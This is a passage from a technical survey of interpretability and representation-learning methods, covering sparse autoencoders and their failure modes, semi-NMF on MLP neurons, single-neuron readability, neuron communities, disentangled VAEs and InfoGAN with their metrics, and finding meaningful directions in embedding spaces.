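In both NMF and SAEs, the amount of each feature can't be negative, so features can only be added together. But an SAE's directions can have negative entries, so one feature can cancel part of another. The explanation for why NMF tends to find parts therefore doesn't apply to SAEs, which have to rely on sparseness alone.

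The early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic split the activations of a 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

The encoder makes an SAE fast, but it also limits what a single unit can pick out. Without Top-K, a unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Suppose a food has a sweetness of 5.5 and a sourness of 5, halfway between honey and lemon. Any unit that is active for both honey and lemon is also active for this food. Requiring several units to be active together doesn't help, because each has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a group of such units can single out a concept only if the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex region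 that contains all its members, contains no non-members. A larger dictionary doesn't remove this limit. A Top-K unit can avoid it because its active region may consist of several pieces.

### Where sparse autoencoders fail

Some failures follow from the loss itself. Suppose a network represents sweetness along one axis and a property specific to honey along another, so that a typical sweet food has the activation (1, 0) and honey has (1, 1). An SAE could learn these two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Honey's code would then be one unit of each, which adds up to 2. But the SAE could also learn (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and honey's code would be 1.41 units of the second direction and none of the first. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second has a lower loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller.

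The resulting unit is active for sweet foods other than honey. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one. Someone who reads the unit's top examples will label it "sweet" and won't notice that honey is missing. A monitor built on such a unit would miss the same cases without warning.

A related problem is feature splitting, where one feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower features in an SAE with a larger dictionary. A weekday feature might become separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The user therefore partly decides how narrow the features are by choosing a dictionary size, as the user of NMF does by choosing r.

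The features found also depend on the random numbers that start the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured this for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same vector. About 30% of features had a close match in a second training run when the transcoder had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when it had a million. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can function alike without having the same features. If two runs on the same network give different dictionaries, at most one of them can list exactly the features the network uses.

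When researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, many of the features again looked readable. One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but average readability scores often can't distinguish them from features of the input, so an SAE result needs a random network as a control.

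Comparisons with simpler tools were also disappointing. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways to detect concepts in Gemma 2 models and to steer the models towards them. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, SAEs did worse than simple methods such as difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average activation with it. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Kantamneni and colleagues found, also in 2025, that SAEs did not outperform logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, on 113 yes-or-no tasks.

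Despite these comparisons, SAEs are still useful because they can suggest concepts nobody was looking for, while difference-in-means and logistic regression need labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. When the concept is known in advance, the added complexity of an SAE has been hard to justify.

The problems remain open. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the whole field, Barez, Wu and colleagues devote separate sections to features that never activate, duplicate features, absorption and splitting, and instability across training runs. They also doubt whether current methods for studying a network's internals can catch the dangerous behaviours that ordinary testing misses. SAEs and transcoders are still among the main tools in use.

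### Semi-NMF on MLP activations

An SAE on the residual stream learns its directions from scratch, so they need not correspond to the parts of the network that do the computing. Factorising the neurons' values keeps the blocks linked to those parts, because each block is a group of neurons. Image researchers had done this for some time. In 2023 Thomas Fel and colleagues published CRAFT, which applied NMF to an image model's activations for many image crops and explained each block by the crops that contained the most of it.

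Plain NMF works there because the activations are never negative. In language models they often are. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, therefore used semi-NMF, which keeps only half of the ban on negative numbers. If A holds the values of all the neurons in one MLP, with one column per token, the aim is to find

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entry in Y.

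Each column of Z is a feature, made up of neurons with positive or negative weights. Each column of Y shows how much of each feature is present at one token.

The three recipes show the drawback of this relaxation. NMF described them with a block of sugar and butter, (1, 1, 0), and a block of vinegar, (0, 0, 1). Semi-NMF can also fit them exactly with (1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1). Shortbread is then the sum of both blocks, pickle is the second alone, and the sauce is the first plus twice the second. None of these amounts is negative, but the first block now removes vinegar, so it no longer matches a combination of ingredients that a cook would recognise.

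Sparseness can fix this. If each block may contain at most two ingredients, (1, 1, −1) is ruled out and the original pair is the only exact answer, apart from scaling. Shafran and colleagues impose such a limit with a winner-take-all step, which keeps a fixed percentage of the entries in each column of Z, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. This limits the number of neurons per feature, whereas an SAE limits the number of features per token. The rest of the algorithm alternates between updating Z and Y. It sets Z to AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹, the best choice for the current Y, then holds Z fixed and improves Y with a multiplicative update that makes no entry negative, much as in Lee and Seung's method.

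Multiplying a feature z by the MLP's output matrix gives W_out z, the vector that this group of neurons adds to the residual stream. The table Y records which tokens contributed to the feature. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was strongest on forms of the word "resonate", and another on phrases about enacting or establishing something, such as police enacting curfews.

To test whether the features respond to concepts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from its top contexts, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activation. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average. For example, averages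 of 0.30 and 0.20 give a score of log 1.5, or 0.41.

The test covered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Across most layers, more than 75% of the features scored above zero. That is a modest standard, because a feature passes if it responds even slightly more to sentences that fit its description, and a feature unrelated to its description would pass about half the time. The comparison with SAEs is more informative. Semi-NMF did about as well as, or better than, large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it beat SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features.

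The steering test measured whether the features affect the output. The researchers gave Llama and Gemma the opening "I think that" and added each feature or its negative at seven strengths. They generated eight continuations for each setting, 112 in all. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and each feature's final score was that of its best setting. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means too, although that method learned from 72 sentences with each concept and 72 without it.

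Changing what the model writes by adding a feature is better evidence that the model uses the feature than any description is. But it isn't quite an independent test. In later layers, the label came from the words that a feature makes more or less likely, so a feature that merely promotes a few words can score well. Adding a large amount of a feature also doesn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary text. And semi-NMF has only been tried with fewer than 500 features, while a large SAE has many thousands, so the test compares a small set of features with random samples from much bigger dictionaries.

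### A hierarchy of weekdays

Semi-NMF can also factorise the features it finds. Shafran and colleagues factorised GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences about units of time, then repeatedly factorised Z, using fewer features each time. Features for single days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, which then merged into a general "day of the week" feature. Features for JavaScript and Python also merged into one for programming.

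The features merge because they share neurons. The features for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each also has some of its own. Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with the working days. To check whether this pattern affects the output, the researchers amplified groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in each day's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

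| Neurons amplified | Effect on their own day | Effect on the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's own | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Thursday's own | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Sunday's own | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The core neurons promote days of the week in general, and the others promote particular days. The separation is imperfect. For example, Thursday's neurons also raise Wednesday slightly. But the result makes feature splitting seem less of a problem. If the network builds "Sunday" from a general part and a specific part, then an SAE that finds one day-of-the-week feature at one size and seven separate days at another may be describing the same structure at two levels of detail.

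### Are single neurons readable after all?

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field gave up on neurons for the wrong reason. Its main example is InceptionV1, the old image model with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the design rather than to superposition. With newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

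Most of the remaining polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The audit of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% have no explanation yet. thezvi quotes Cammarata describing another neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of computer code and some Bengali, which turned out to be about "pr" as well when decoded and translated.

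The "pr" neuron looked like a jumble because the reader couldn't read the inputs. With "do it yourself", one can explain how the neuron got there, but whether it still has a single meaning depends on how broadly "related" is defined. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Neel Nanda's objection that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found contrary evidence in AlexNet, another early image model, where the most important principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the most important neurons.

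*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) avoids the argument about labels by looking at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still do unrelated things in different contexts, so this doesn't prove that each neuron has one meaning, but it makes a neuron's contribution to a particular answer easier to interpret.

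Shone and Dunlap also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Two studies measured how many neurons a reader would have to follow. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, backed up Cammarata's essay with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, and keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those sub-networks raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family,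 the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

If neurons are natural units of the network, a good factorisation should recover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the same MLPs and found that many features were near-copies of one neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, a share that rose with model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

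Much of the instability between training runs comes from features that aren't neuron copies. In the transcoders with 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron copies had a close match in the second run, against 9% of the other features. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. That 1% is over 11,000 features, slightly more than the number of matching neuron copies. So some structure beyond single neurons recurs, but it is a small fraction of what the transcoder learns.

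The researchers then kept only the most active neurons for each token and passed the MLP's output through one trained linear map. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than when a transcoder replaced the MLP, even though the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. So some of what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction but has little effect on the predictions. This is the clearest sign that low reconstruction error, which both NMF and SAEs aim for, is a poor guide to what the network uses.

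Neurons matched transcoder features for readability only at their highest activation values, and became more mixed at lower ones. They were also bad at representing very specific things. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature had the right phrase in its top example 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. The neurons still separated texts with and without the phrases almost perfectly, so a high detection score doesn't show that a unit specifically represents what it detects.

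### Small groups of neurons

Semi-NMF looks for groups of neurons that work together, which are a middle ground between single neurons and large learned dictionaries. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without factorising activations. For each of ten million texts, they estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most influenced the next word. They linked neurons that were influential together more often than expected by chance, then split the resulting graph into groups.

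One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The text "Diagnostic services play an" normally continues with "essential", but without the six neurons the model's top prediction becomes "crucial". The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. On texts ending in "an", switching off the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping these six, plus four neurons that are active almost everywhere, and switching off the rest of the roughly 86,000 in those layers gave a median of 0.05.

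Removing the six neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. One of them, in layer 14, restores most of the effect by itself, yet removing it alone changes almost nothing because the other five can make up for it. Other groups lack such backups. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The search found thousands of groups of neurons, including groups for closing brackets, copying file names and addition. For 10.3% of new texts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons accounted for the MLP's contribution to the prediction in one or more layers, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of texts had a group that did so for twelve or more layers. The method covers only the last token of each text and puts each neuron in one group at a time, so it must miss some groups. For the remaining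 texts, nobody yet knows whether the search missed such groups or whether the computation is spread over too many neurons.

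## Can a network be trained to give each factor its own dimension?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and semi-NMF to look for readable units in an already trained network. To get a disentangled representation, they instead train a new network to give each factor of variation, such as the size, position or rotation of a shape in a picture, its own dimension. Enlarging the shape then changes one number without changing the others. In the late 2010s, researchers developed many methods for this, hoping that they could train such networks on unlabelled pictures alone.

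### The variational autoencoder

Most of these methods start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image into a short vector, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. For each dimension of the code, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. During training, the decoder receives a random value drawn from the bell curve (Gaussian distribution) with that mean and standard deviation, so it has to rebuild the image from a noisy code.

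The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for every dimension. The penalty is the KL divergence between the encoder's bell curve and a standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one dimension, it equals

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A dimension that carries no information about the image can keep μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the KL penalty is zero. With a mean of 1, the penalty is 0.82 if σ is 0.5 and 2.31 if σ is 0.1. Training therefore favors precise values only where they improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

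### A heavier penalty

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied this penalty by a number β:

loss = reconstruction error + β × penalty.

A β-VAE with β = 1 is an ordinary VAE. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE at β = 150 on pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four dimensions, while the β-VAE used two.

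A heavy penalty explains why the network uses few dimensions, but not why each dimension should match a factor. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the match arises because the encoder adds noise to each dimension separately and some factors need more precision than others. For example, misplacing a shape by a few pixels badly damages the reconstruction, while getting its size slightly wrong does less harm.

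Suppose position tolerates noise with a σ of 0.1 and size tolerates 0.5. If a dimension's noisy values have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, its average penalty is −ln σ. Separate dimensions for position and size then have a total penalty of 2.30 + 0.69 ≈ 3.00. If the axes are instead at 45 degrees to the factors, position depends equally on both dimensions, so both need a σ of 0.1 and the total is 4.61. The penalty is lower with separate dimensions, and a larger β increases the difference.

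But if both factors needed a σ of 0.1, either code would have a penalty of 4.61. Horizontal and vertical position are equally important to the reconstruction, so we can't conclude from this argument that they will separate. Higgins and colleagues found in their experiments that the dimensions did line up with horizontal and vertical position, a result they describe as very common but not guaranteed.

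Burgess and colleagues tested the rest of the explanation by giving a simplified model the true factors and gradually raising a limit on the total penalty. At a limit of 3.1, the model reproduced only the shape's position. It also reproduced the shape's size by 7.3, its type by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8.

The heavier penalty also makes reconstructions blurrier. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains this by splitting the penalty in two. One part pushes the codes of the whole dataset towards independent bell curves, which helps to separate factors. The other limits how much information each code carries about its image, and with a high β too little may remain to recover the factors. Disentanglement therefore rises with β and then falls. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues increased only the penalty on dependence between dimensions,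 which gave a better trade-off.

To score their models, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares. They took pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, and differed in the others. A linear classifier then had to identify the shared factor from the average difference between the paired pictures' codes.

| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2% |
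| PCA | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

Chen, Li and colleagues point out that the test doesn't measure whether the factors line up with the axes. The β-VAE scored 99.2% even though it used two dimensions for rotation instead of one, and PCA beat the ordinary VAE although its components generally don't match the factors.

### InfoGAN

InfoGAN, in the table, came a year before β-VAE and is based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The generator can combine its random inputs in any way, so a single input usually has no clear meaning.

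Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, reserved a few inputs as a code c and left the rest, z, as noise. Training rewards the generator for images from which one can recover c. The reward is based on the mutual information between c and the image x = G(z, c):

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x).

H(c) is the entropy of the code, which measures the uncertainty about c before anyone sees the image, and H(c | x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing the second term requires the exact probability of every code given an image, which is not available. A further network therefore estimates it as Q(c | x), and training maximises a lower bound:

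I(c; x) ≥ average of ln Q(c | x) + H(c).

The closer Q comes to the true probabilities, the closer the bound comes to the mutual information.

For handwritten digits, the researchers chose one code with ten equally likely values and two continuous codes. The bound soon reached ln 10, or 2.30, the most information a ten-valued code can carry. Changing the ten-valued code usually changed the digit. When they matched each of its values to a digit, the code classified digits with an error of 5%, although training had used no labels. The continuous codes controlled slant and width. On computer-generated faces, codes controlled the direction of the head, its elevation, the lighting and the width of the face. On 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they controlled features such as glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

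InfoGAN relied on more human guidance than "unsupervised" suggests. Choosing a code with ten values for images of ten digits uses prior knowledge of the number of classes. For the computer-generated faces and chairs, the researchers used different settings for different factors and showed whichever of five runs best resembled earlier results from labelled data. Higgins and colleagues note that InfoGAN's continuous code for chairs captured either their direction or their width, while a single β-VAE captured both, along with the style of the legs.

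### Measuring disentanglement

A few good pictures are weak evidence that each factor has its own dimension, so researchers have proposed numerical measures. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, they find the two dimensions that carry the most information about it, subtract the smaller amount from the larger, and divide the difference by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these values over all factors.

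The DCI measures instead train a probe to predict the factors from the code and record how much each dimension contributes. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, define them as follows. Let R be a table of these contributions, with a row for each of L dimensions and a column for each of K factors, where each column adds up to 1. Disentanglement (D) is high if each dimension helps to predict only one factor. If Pᵢ is row i of R, rescaled to add up to 1, that dimension's score is

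Dᵢ = 1 − entropy of Pᵢ, using logarithms to base K.

D averages these scores, giving more weight to dimensions that contribute more. Completeness (C) does the same for the columns, using base L, and is high if each factor needs only one dimension. Informativeness (I) measures how well the probe predicts the factors.

Suppose a square is either small or large and either on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally common. Each factor then has one bit of entropy. The table gives each dimension's information about size and position, in that order, for four possible codes.

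| Code | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | MIG | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size stored twice | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Both factors in one dimension | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the code stores size twice, the gap for size is 1 − 1 = 0 and the gap for position is 1 − 0 = 1, so the MIG is 0.5. If the probe uses both copies equally, the column for size is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its base-3 entropy is 0.63, so the completeness for size is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The completeness for position is 1, and the average of the two is 0.68.

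The last code gives each of the four combinations its own value on a single dimension. Its MIG is perfect even though that dimension mixes both factors, and only D detects the mixing. The rotated code scores zero on all three measures, yet a linear probe can recover both factors from it without error.

The choice of probe also affects the scores. Eastwood and colleagues tested representations of about a million photographs of a robot arm, with seven known factors. Across three types of probe, D was between 0.10 and 0.15 for the ordinary VAE and between 0.39 and 0.46 for the β-VAE. For raw pixels, D was 0.22 with a small neural network as the probe and 0.84 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. By the random-forest score, raw pixels were more disentangled than any of the learned representations. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) also found that scores from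 tree-based probes depend heavily on settings such as tree depth.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can find the factors from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes assumptions that happen to suit the data. Their theorem concerns a vector z of two or more independent factors. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

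- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- changing any one component of z changes every component of f(z), almost everywhere.

If the factors are independent and follow standard bell curves, a rotation can mix them without changing their joint distribution. With two factors, the cloud of points is round, so it looks the same after any rotation.

For other distributions, the proof first converts each factor's values so that they follow a bell curve. Suppose size and position vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and an object has the values (0.50, 0.84). On a standard bell curve, the points with 50% and 84% of the area to their left are 0 and 1, so the object's values become (0, 1). Rotating this point by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.24, 0.76). If only the size changes, from 0.50 to 0.84, the same steps give (0.50, 0.92), so both new coordinates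 change. Yet over all objects, the new coordinates also vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1.

Suppose a decoder g produces the pictures from z. A second decoder that first undoes f and then applies g would produce the same pictures, equally often, from f(z). A method that receives only the pictures will return the same code in both cases. If the code's dimensions match the factors in z, they can't match those in f(z).

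This doesn't rule out success on a particular dataset. β-VAE assumes separate noise on each dimension, which can select the right axes when the factors need different precision.

### Twelve thousand models

To test how well the assumptions work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, including β-VAE and its successors, with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets, and scored the results on six measures. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because of its seed.

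A user would therefore need to recognise the good runs, but the measures of disentanglement require the true factors. Quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify them. The researchers also chose a setting by its disentanglement score and compared it with a random choice on a new seed. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and measure stayed the same, 59.3% when the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both changed.

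Locatello and colleagues also doubted the practical benefits of disentanglement. They found that classifiers didn't reliably need fewer examples when starting from representations with higher disentanglement scores, although many researchers had expected that they would. They point out that this result might change with models that disentangle more reliably.

### Information that identifies the factors

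The theorem applies only if the learner has nothing but unlabelled, unrelated examples. Several kinds of additional information can identify the right axes.

The simplest way to give a factor its own dimension is to label some of the examples. If part of the dataset has labels for the shape's size, training can require one dimension to match them. A few labels can also help to choose between trained models, which is how Higgins and colleagues suggest setting β.

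Pairs of examples can replace labels. Suppose two pictures differ only in size, and the difference between their codes is (1, 0). If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the same difference would be (0.71, 0.71). A penalty on the sum of absolute differences would rise from 1 to 1.41, so minimising it favours the original axes. Nobody has to label which factor changed, and consecutive video frames may provide such pairs ready-made. But if size and colour always change together, pairs can't separate them.

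An auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of a recording, helps separate the factors if it changes how much they vary. Suppose size has a variance of 4 and position a variance of 1 in pictures from one camera, and the reverse in pictures from another. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the two coordinates have a covariance of 1.5 for the first camera and −1.5 for the second. Apart from rescaling and reordering, the original axes are the only ones on which the coordinates are uncorrelated for both cameras. This argument covers only linear mixtures, but in 2016 Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka used changes over time to prove a related result for nonlinear ones.

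Sparse interactions can play the same role for robots and other systems that act. Pushing a block changes its position but not its colour or shape, so a learner can look for axes on which each action changes only a few coordinates.

### The Conceptual VAE

*Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) proposed using InfoGAN's codes as the dimensions of a conceptual space. The Conceptual VAE of Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) also links its dimensions to words. They trained it on 3,000 pictures of simple shapes, each with a label for colour, size, shape and position, such as "green, medium, triangle, bottom".

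An ordinary VAE pulls the codes of all images towards the same standard bell curve. The Conceptual VAE instead learns a bell curve for each word and pulls an image's code towards the curves for its labels. For a green triangle, the penalty on the colour dimension measures the distance from the curve for *green*, and the penalty on the shape dimension measures the distance from the curve for *triangle*. The labels determine which dimension stands for which domain. Two spare dimensions can store anything the labels leave out.

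To classify a new picture, the model compares the picture's bell curve on each dimension with those of the words and picks the word with the lowest KL divergence. The table shows the learned curves for colours and the result for an imaginary picture with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.77 | −0.08 | 0.83 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
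| KL divergence from the picture | about 65 | about 17 | about 1 |

The picture is therefore red. On test pictures, the model was right every time for colour and shape, 99% of the time for size and 97% for position. With 12,000 training pictures but only one label for each, it still reached 95% for size and 92% for position.

The words also ended up in a sensible order, although nothing in the labels required it. *Medium* lay between *small* and *large*, and in a version with more colours the order was blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green. A single dimension has to cut the circle of hues somewhere, and in this version the cut put blue and green, which are neighbours in the rainbow, at opposite ends. Other runs cut the circle elsewhere. The model learned only domains that someone had named and labelled, and only from very simple pictures.

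### Real data and large models

Recent work has moved away from toy shapes and usually gives the network additional information. *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (2025) reports a trend towards diffusion models (the type behind many image generators) guided by language or known structure. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) describes a model trained with weak supervision on artificial shapes with known factors and then transferred to real microscope images. Classification was considerably more accurate when the model started from the features of an existing vision network instead of raw pixels. *RePercENT* (2026) extends disentanglement to combinations of many kinds of data and was tested on nine kinds in total.

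Progress on the original goal has been slower. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) compared methods on video, audio and other sequences with several factors. All of them fell clearly short, especially on complex, high-level factors, and the plain VAE sometimes scored highest.

Even a perfect method of this kind would not explain an existing network. A β-VAE trained on a language model's texts would describe the texts, not the language model. The β-VAE's decoder is also an ordinary neural network, so knowing that a dimension stands for size doesn't explain how the decoder draws a larger shape.

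The measures can, however, be applied to existing models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied them to sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could control the correlation between any two of these. The autoencoders' features had high disentanglement, because most responded to only one concept, but low completeness, because a probe generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could.

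One autoencoder variant learned from the differences between pairs of sentences. Shruti Joshi and colleagues have proved that the concepts that change within a pair are identifiable with this approach. The variant's scores for finding the concepts stayed steady even when two concepts were completely correlated in the training data. At correlations up to about 0.9, however, simple probes trained on labels found the concepts better than any autoencoder.

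Mueller and colleagues found that steering with a concept's best feature often changed several other concepts too, although high disentanglement suggests that it would change only that one. A dimension can therefore respond to one factor in the input and still influence many in the output.

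## How are meaningful directions found when the axes mean nothing?

In a space that already exists, researchers can leave the axes alone and search for directions that rank objects by some quality.

In the loosest sense, a feature is a direction if there is a vector w such that w·p is larger for objects with more of the feature, where p is an object's point. Jameel and Schockaert (2016), in *Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning*, set a stricter condition. If x is the amount of the feature an object has, then

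p·w = (cx + d)‖w‖

for two constants c and d. Equal steps along the line then correspond to equal differences in the feature, so the direction gives amounts as well as a ranking. Since distances alone can't identify w, each method has to bring in other information.

### Directions from reviews

Derrac and Schockaert (2015), in *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, got this information from ordinary texts. They collected reviews of 15,000 films, tasting notes on 330 varieties of wine, and the tags that Flickr users had attached to photos of 1,383 types of place, such as bakeries and bogs. They described each object by a list of word weights. The weight of word t for object e is

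max(0, log [p(e,t) / (p(e) p(t))]),

where p(e,t) is the share of all words in the collection that are uses of t in texts about e, p(e) is the share that come from texts about e, and p(t) is the share that are t. If *zombie* is 20 times as common in one film's reviews as in the whole collection, its weight is ln 20, or 3.0. A word that is no more common than usual has a weight of zero.

The researchers computed the angle between every two lists and applied multidimensional scaling to these angles. This method places objects in a space, here with 20 to 200 dimensions, so that the distances between them match the given differences as closely as possible. They chose it over NMF because distances in an NMF space don't necessarily measure dissimilarity, but the axes that multidimensional scaling produces have no meaning.

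Derrac and Schockaert then used the words again to find directions. For films, they had 22,903 candidate words and phrases, each found in the reviews of at least 100 films. For each candidate, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The groups were the films whose reviews contain the word or phrase and the films whose reviews don't. The direction perpendicular to the boundary became the direction for that word or phrase.

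Suppose reviewers of the four foods use the word "sweet" for honey (9, 1) and banana (7, 2) but not for cucumber (2, 2) or lemon (2, 9). The widest gap between the two groups runs from cucumber to banana, so the boundary is halfway, at a sweetness of 4.5, and the direction perpendicular to it is sweetness. This also works after the 45-degree rotation, because the boundary rotates with the points. The direction matches sweetness exactly only because banana and cucumber are equally sour. If cucumber had a sourness of 4, the direction would be (5, −2), which partly measures low sourness.

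Most words don't describe a quality of the object, so the next task is to discard those that the classifier separates badly. Accuracy is a poor guide. If 50 of 1,000 films have *zombie* in their reviews, a classifier that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. Derrac and Schockaert used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

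The classifier that always outputs "no" has a kappa of 0. One that finds 40 of the 50 films and wrongly picks 20 others is 97% accurate, compared with the 89.6% expected by chance, which gives it a kappa of 0.71.

To choose the main directions, the researchers kept words with a kappa of at least 0.5. They took the highest-scoring word first, then repeatedly added the word whose direction was least similar to those already chosen, until they had twice as many directions as the space has dimensions. They grouped every other word with a kappa of at least 0.1 with the closest chosen word, then averaged the directions in each cluster to get its final direction. Projecting the films onto this direction ranks them.

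| Film direction | Other terms in its cluster |
|---|---|
| scary | shivers, chills, goosebumps |
| political | socialism, terrorism, corruption |
| budget | b movies, independent films |
| vhs | laserdisc, videotape |

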